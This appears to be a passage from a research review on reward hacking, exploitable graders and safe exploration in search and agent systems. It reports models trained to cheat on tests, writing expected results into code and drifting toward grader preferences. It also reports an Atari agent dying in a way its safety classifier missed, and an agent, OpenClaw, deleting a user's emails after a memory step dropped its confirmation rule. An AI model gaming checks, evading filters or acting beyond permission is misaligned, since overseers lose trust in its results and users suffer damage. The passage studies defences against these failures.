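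Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained two other models to cheat on tests. These allow a closer comparison because each has an unmodified counterpart. On one style choice, the training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, which had taken up cheating less strongly. Training that rewards one kind of cheating thus seems to make models more responsive to graders in general, though how much varies between models.

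Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the change. On tests designed to bring out thoughts about graders, the early and late versions of o3 mentioned graders in similar shares of transcripts, 30% to 32%. The problem also extends beyond experimental versions. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* states that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code.

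These experiments tested only models that solve tasks, not models that write them. But a model rewarded when a judge accepts its tasks is also learning from a grader, so it is probably vulnerable to the same problem. SCOPE's challenger drifted towards generic tasks after Kwan and colleagues removed two filters, which shows that task writers do respond to gaps in what their reward checks.

### Does an exact check hold?

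The best direct evidence on exact and learned checks comes from *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), which ran the same search against three checks on 40 tasks. At each of 250 steps, the search proposed 16 changes to a program and applied the one that the check scored highest. The researchers also calculated each program's true score.

| Check | True score at the end | How much the check overestimated |
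|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.869 | not applicable |
| Learned, never updated | 0.178 | 0.037 |
| Learned, corrected against true results every round | 0.297 | −0.101 |

More search produced better programs when the check was exact. With a fixed learned check, the search reached the highest score it could get within about 15 steps and made no real progress after that. Regularly correcting the learned check raised the true score by 67%, and the score was still rising at the end. However, the corrected check had also become too strict about the kind of program the search produced, so it would presumably reject some good candidates.

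The result strongly supports exact checks, but the learned check in this experiment was a simple model. The search might have taken longer to exploit a large language model. Still, the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks learned checks below checks that run code, because researchers can measure a learned check's accuracy but not guarantee it. But many conditions, such as whether a task is harmless, have no exact check.

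### Keeping the check out of reach

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of how well agents build on their own code, treats every submission as a possible attack. The grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and ignores any build the agent left behind. It runs the program under a user account that cannot read the expected answers or write to the reward file, and ends all the agent's processes before calculating the reward. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) similarly recompiles each proof alone in a clean folder and lists the assumptions the proof depends on.

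These measures are based on how the known attacks work, and an agent almost certainly can't delete a file it has no access to. But neither project reports a controlled comparison of the same agents with and without the protection, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Protection can also be incomplete. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, the evaluator runs as a separate service so that the agent can't alter the records or the count of attempts, but the agent could still read the project's folder, possibly including earlier solutions.

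Isolating a check from the search does not fix the check's errors. Ofria's organisms had no access to the test environment's code, but their descendants still got past the test.

### Fresh tests, better checks and less selection

A candidate can fit itself to a test only if the test stays the same for long enough or is known in advance. The official tests for some tasks in *Multi-step SWE* are public, so an agent could hard-code the answers. The grader therefore also uses altered versions whose answers the agent has never seen. For the Lua interpreter task, the grader includes programs that must stop with an error, because an interpreter that never reports errors would pass all the other tests.

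There is no controlled test of fresh tests as a defence here either. The closest evidence is Ofria's change from fixed to random inputs, which reduced the problem but didn't end it. Fresh tests remove the advantage of recognising particular questions, but a trick that works on all tests of that kind still works. Varied training may even encourage such general tricks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training, which predicts that variety favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

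Designers can also look for a check's weaknesses before they train against it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) proposes an audit for checks that err on the side of accepting. One audit is unlikely to be enough for a long training run. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a cycle in coding agents, in which a check guides the model until the model outgrows it, and someone then has to improve the check before the model can progress further. It concludes that no check is yet thorough and hard to exploit while also using few resources.

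The remaining option is to select less strongly. In the example with a million candidates, selecting the top 10% of accepted candidates instead of the top 0.1% would reduce the bad share from 22% to 0.22%, because the same 200 bad candidates would be among 89,120 selected. The average score would be lower, and the designer would need a use for so many candidates. Choosing at random among those that pass, as a minimal criterion does, would reduce the bad share to 0.02% in a single round, though easy ways of passing could still spread over many generations.

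Some results from training also suggest this. The early version of o3 followed the grader much less than the late one, and R-Zero's scores fell after its third round. But both comparisons are between different points in one run, and much besides the amount of selection had changed between them. A proper test would use the same generator and the same imperfect filter, vary only the number of candidates kept or the length of training, and have people judge the results. None of these studies did that, so the case for weaker selection still depends mainly on arithmetic.

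## Can a search avoid ever testing a dangerous candidate?

Ofria could correct his filter twice because the organisms that got past it did no damage outside the computer. If a new controller makes a real robot fall down the stairs, rejecting the controller afterwards does not repair the robot. The search has to estimate how dangerous a candidate is before testing it, although testing is usually what reveals how the candidate behaves.

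Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, distinguish what they call safe optimisation from ordinary constrained search, where testing an infeasible candidate does no serious harm. In safe optimisation, every violation causes an irreversible loss, and the run ends once it reaches its limit on unsafe tests. A laboratory with several copies of a machine might allow a few such tests, but the limit is usually zero when the tests are on a patient.

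### Two proposed benchmarks

Ecoffet and colleagues call the problem selective discovery and suggest two ways to measure progress. One uses an earlier MAP-Elites experiment that evolved images, with a cell for each category that an image classifier could recognise. Given lists of wanted and forbidden categories, the search has to find high-scoring images for the wanted ones without ever finding one for a forbidden category. The designer can influence the search only through the choice of parents. If "rifle" were forbidden, for instance, the search might stop breeding from images that resemble a revolver.

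In the simpler benchmark, a novelty search program has to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall.

A limited literature search found no published run of either benchmark. The closest match was an experiment in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Reichenbach and Cully, 2022). A simulated six-legged robot had to learn to walk in every direction while staying inside a circle with a radius of two metres. Neural networks predicted where each new controller would take the robot, and the program tested only controllers predicted to keep it inside. If the robot left the circle anyway, the program brought it back using a previously tested controller.

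| Method | Steps outside the circle | Times someone had to put the robot back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality-diversity search | 908 | 54 |
| With predictions, but no safety rule | 1,039.5 | 114 |
| With predictions and the safety rule | 1 | 0 |

These are averages over ten runs of 10,000 steps. The safe version took about ten steps outside the circle in total, and the spread between runs implies that at least nine of them were in the same run. However, the program had a map of the dangerous area, and the robot could walk back after leaving the circle.

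Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, used the method on a real four-legged robot, which learned for two hours without supervision. The robot left the permitted area for good after about 100 tests on average when they removed the recovery step but kept the predictions, and after 1,400 when they kept recovery but removed the predictions. Recovery therefore protected the robot more than prediction did. The first ten controllers were random because the networks had no data yet, and in one experiment these alone took the robot out of the area, so a search that must avoid every mistake needs a safer way to start.

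### Spreading out from a known safe point

SafeOpt, an algorithm by Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, starts from at least one candidate that the designer knows to be safe. Each candidate x has an unknown score f(x), and testing it is safe if the score is at least h. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results so far to give each candidate a pessimistic estimate ℓ(x) and an optimistic one u(x). The true score very probably lies between them. The designer also supplies L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance between two candidates. In each round, SafeOpt does the following:

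1. It adds a candidate x′ to the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
2. It marks the safe candidates that could still be the best, because their optimistic estimate is at least as high as every pessimistic estimate in the set.
3. It marks the safe candidates that would allow it to add new ones if their optimistic estimate were right.
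4. It tests the marked candidate with the widest gap between its two estimates, then updates the model.

Suppose a robot has one setting, x, between 0 and 20. The minimum safe score is 20, and the score changes by at most 10 per unit of x. If the pessimistic estimate of the score at x = 5 is 50, every setting within (50 − 20)/10 = 3 units is safe, so the safe set runs from 2 to 8. If a test at 8 then gives a pessimistic estimate of 35, the safe set extends to 9.5.

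Step 3 makes the algorithm test unpromising candidates at the edge of the safe set. A simpler version always tested the safe candidate with the highest optimistic estimate, and it sometimes got stuck because it did not expand the set at that edge.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test in a SafeOpt run is safe and the search gets close to the best score it can safely reach. With δ = 0.01, up to one run in 100 may include an unsafe test. They tried SafeOpt on film ratings and on data from electrical stimulation of rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe choice, while a standard search without the safety rule soon made one.

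### Why it cannot cross a gap

Now suppose that every setting between 10 and 12 is unsafe, but the score rises to 90 at x = 19. SafeOpt cannot reach x = 19 from x = 5. Whenever it infers from one setting that another is safe, it also infers that every setting between the two is safe. If it inferred from a setting below 10 that 19 was safe, it would also have to infer that 11 was safe, which is impossible if L is correct. Searches that keep infeasible candidates as stepping stones can cross such a gap, but only by testing candidates inside it.

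A search that avoids unsafe candidates can miss better solutions. On artificial test functions, a search without a safety rule found better scores than the best that SafeOpt could safely reach. Kim and colleagues started six algorithms in an isolated safe region, and none found the best region within 100 tests. One of the six ignored safety altogether, so caution was not the only obstacle.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses gaps between safe regions of the search space by interrupting tests. It first learns the positions and speeds from which a backup controller can still rescue the robot. It then tries a controller from anywhere in the search space and switches to the backup when the robot is about to leave that safe range. This works if the danger builds slowly enough for someone or something to intervene. A generated program can delete a folder in one instruction,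 so the interruption would have to come before that instruction runs.

### When the assumptions are wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on L and on a second number, which limits how irregular the score function can be as a whole. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found that setting this limit too low easily leads to unsafe tests, while setting it very high can leave the algorithm with no new candidates it is allowed to test. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) adds that there is no known way to derive this limit from what engineers usually know about a machine, and concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice.

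Too large a value of L also hurts the search. When Kim and colleagues estimated L from the whole of a test function that was much steeper at its edges than in its safe regions, SafeOpt stayed at poor candidates.

Newer methods estimate these numbers during the search. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the limit on irregularity, with a statistical guarantee, and reports better safety and performance than SafeOpt in simulated control tasks. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) estimates L for an evolutionary search and moves each new candidate to the nearest point that appears safe. On test functions, this search found the best solution with few or no unsafe tests. It also raises its estimate of L after a violation, so part of its protection depends on having already tested unsafe candidates.

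All these methods need a distance measure under which nearby candidates are about equally dangerous. This is plausible for motor settings but often fails for programs, because changing one character in a file path can turn a harmless clean-up script into one that deletes the wrong folder.

### Blocking actions instead of candidates

A dangerous candidate does no harm if something stops its dangerous actions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with agents learning three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the agent and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. A classifier trained to imitate these decisions then took over for the rest of the training.

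The agents caused no catastrophes in *Pong*, where they had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, or in *Space Invaders*, where they were not allowed to shoot their own barriers. In *Road Runner*, where dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier classifier for that game had failed after 16 million frames, another case of a search finding a filter's errors. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay an easy level for points, and it found a way to die that the classifier did not recognise.

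Agents kept causing catastrophes when they were penalized heavily for them but not blocked. In *Pong*, Saunders and colleagues traced this to the agent forgetting what it had learned about catastrophes.

They also estimated the human time that the method needs:

time = seconds per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For *Pong*, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The 166 was low because the agent was still attempting catastrophes often. Rarer dangers take longer to learn this way. At the rate after training, one attempt in 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days.

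### Approvals that expire

SafeOpt never withdraws an approval, which is reasonable if a candidate's score stays the same. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, consider systems that keep producing new kinds of output. They define the estimated risk of an output A at time t as:

R_t(A) = E[harm(A) | M_t]

Here M_t is what an observer has learned from the outputs so far. An output is acceptable if its risk is at most ε. Approval of the whole system fails if one output is acceptable but a later one has a risk above ε. For example, a reviewer might approve a generator after reading 1,000 harmless text-processing programs, and it might later start writing programs that access a network.

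The formula uses the observer's knowledge at time t for both outputs, so it covers later outputs that the observer would already rate as too risky. It leaves out the more worrying case, where a new kind of output is dangerous but the observer still rates its risk as low.

Sheth and colleagues suggest three kinds of constraint for future research but don't test them. One keeps exploration within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe, using methods such as SafeOpt where possible and language-model judges where no formal measure exists. The distance has to be measured from behaviour that someone has checked, because if each new output only has to be close to the previous one, 100 small steps can add up to a large change.

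Another approach is a complexity or novelty budget, which limits how much successive outputs may differ so that reviewers can keep up. This gives people more time to notice a problem, but a short program can be as destructive as a long one.

The third consists of rules that the system must never break, possibly with a language model checking compliance. A rule can be lost if it is stored only in an agent's memory. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an agent, OpenClaw, that had been told to ask before acting on a user's emails. Its software dropped this instruction while condensing the agent's memory, and the agent started deleting emails. A separate program that blocked unconfirmed deletions would not have depended on that memory.

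### Do speed, novelty and safety always conflict?

Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. Their main example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly gained over 300,000 users and 5,400 add-ons within 60 days, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its add-on registry. This fits the claim, but there was no slower or less varied version for comparison.

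Lim and colleagues' experiment contradicts the claim that a search cannot improve safety and novelty together without losing speed, at least if speed means the number of tests. With the same number of tests, the safe version almost eliminated steps outside the circle and found a slightly wider range of behaviours than the version with predictions alone. They credit the wider range to another part of the method, which gave priority to novel controllers, and not to safety itself, but the claim rules out improving both together whatever the cause.

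Dangerous tests can also waste time. *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016) had a damaged humanoid robot learn to crawl in simulation. With ordinary trial and error, about 29 of 30 trials were dangerous. A version with safety constraints found faster ways of crawling safely in every damage condition.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a system already as good as possible on all three can improve on one only by getting worse on another. SafeOpt's gap is an example, because reaching the better region requires either a risky test or extra equipment such as a backup controller. Predictions also take time. Smith and colleagues' robot averaged 600 tests in two hours with predictions and 1,400 without.

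### Objections to constraining open-ended systems

Some researchers expect groups of agents to develop cooperative behaviour without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a long, loosely constrained run, where group dynamics can also make failures worse. Other researchers value open-ended search as a safety tool because it can generate varied attacks for testing a model. Sheth and colleagues agree, but point out that a process that finds unexpected attacks can also fail in unexpected ways.

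The most sceptical view is that constraints on such systems will either fail or remove what makes them useful, and that too much caution delays real benefits. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early study of the risks, not broad limits on development. This answers the worry about delay better than the worry that constraints will fail. If no constraint worked on a particular system, studying its risks would at most give its developers a reason not to deploy it.
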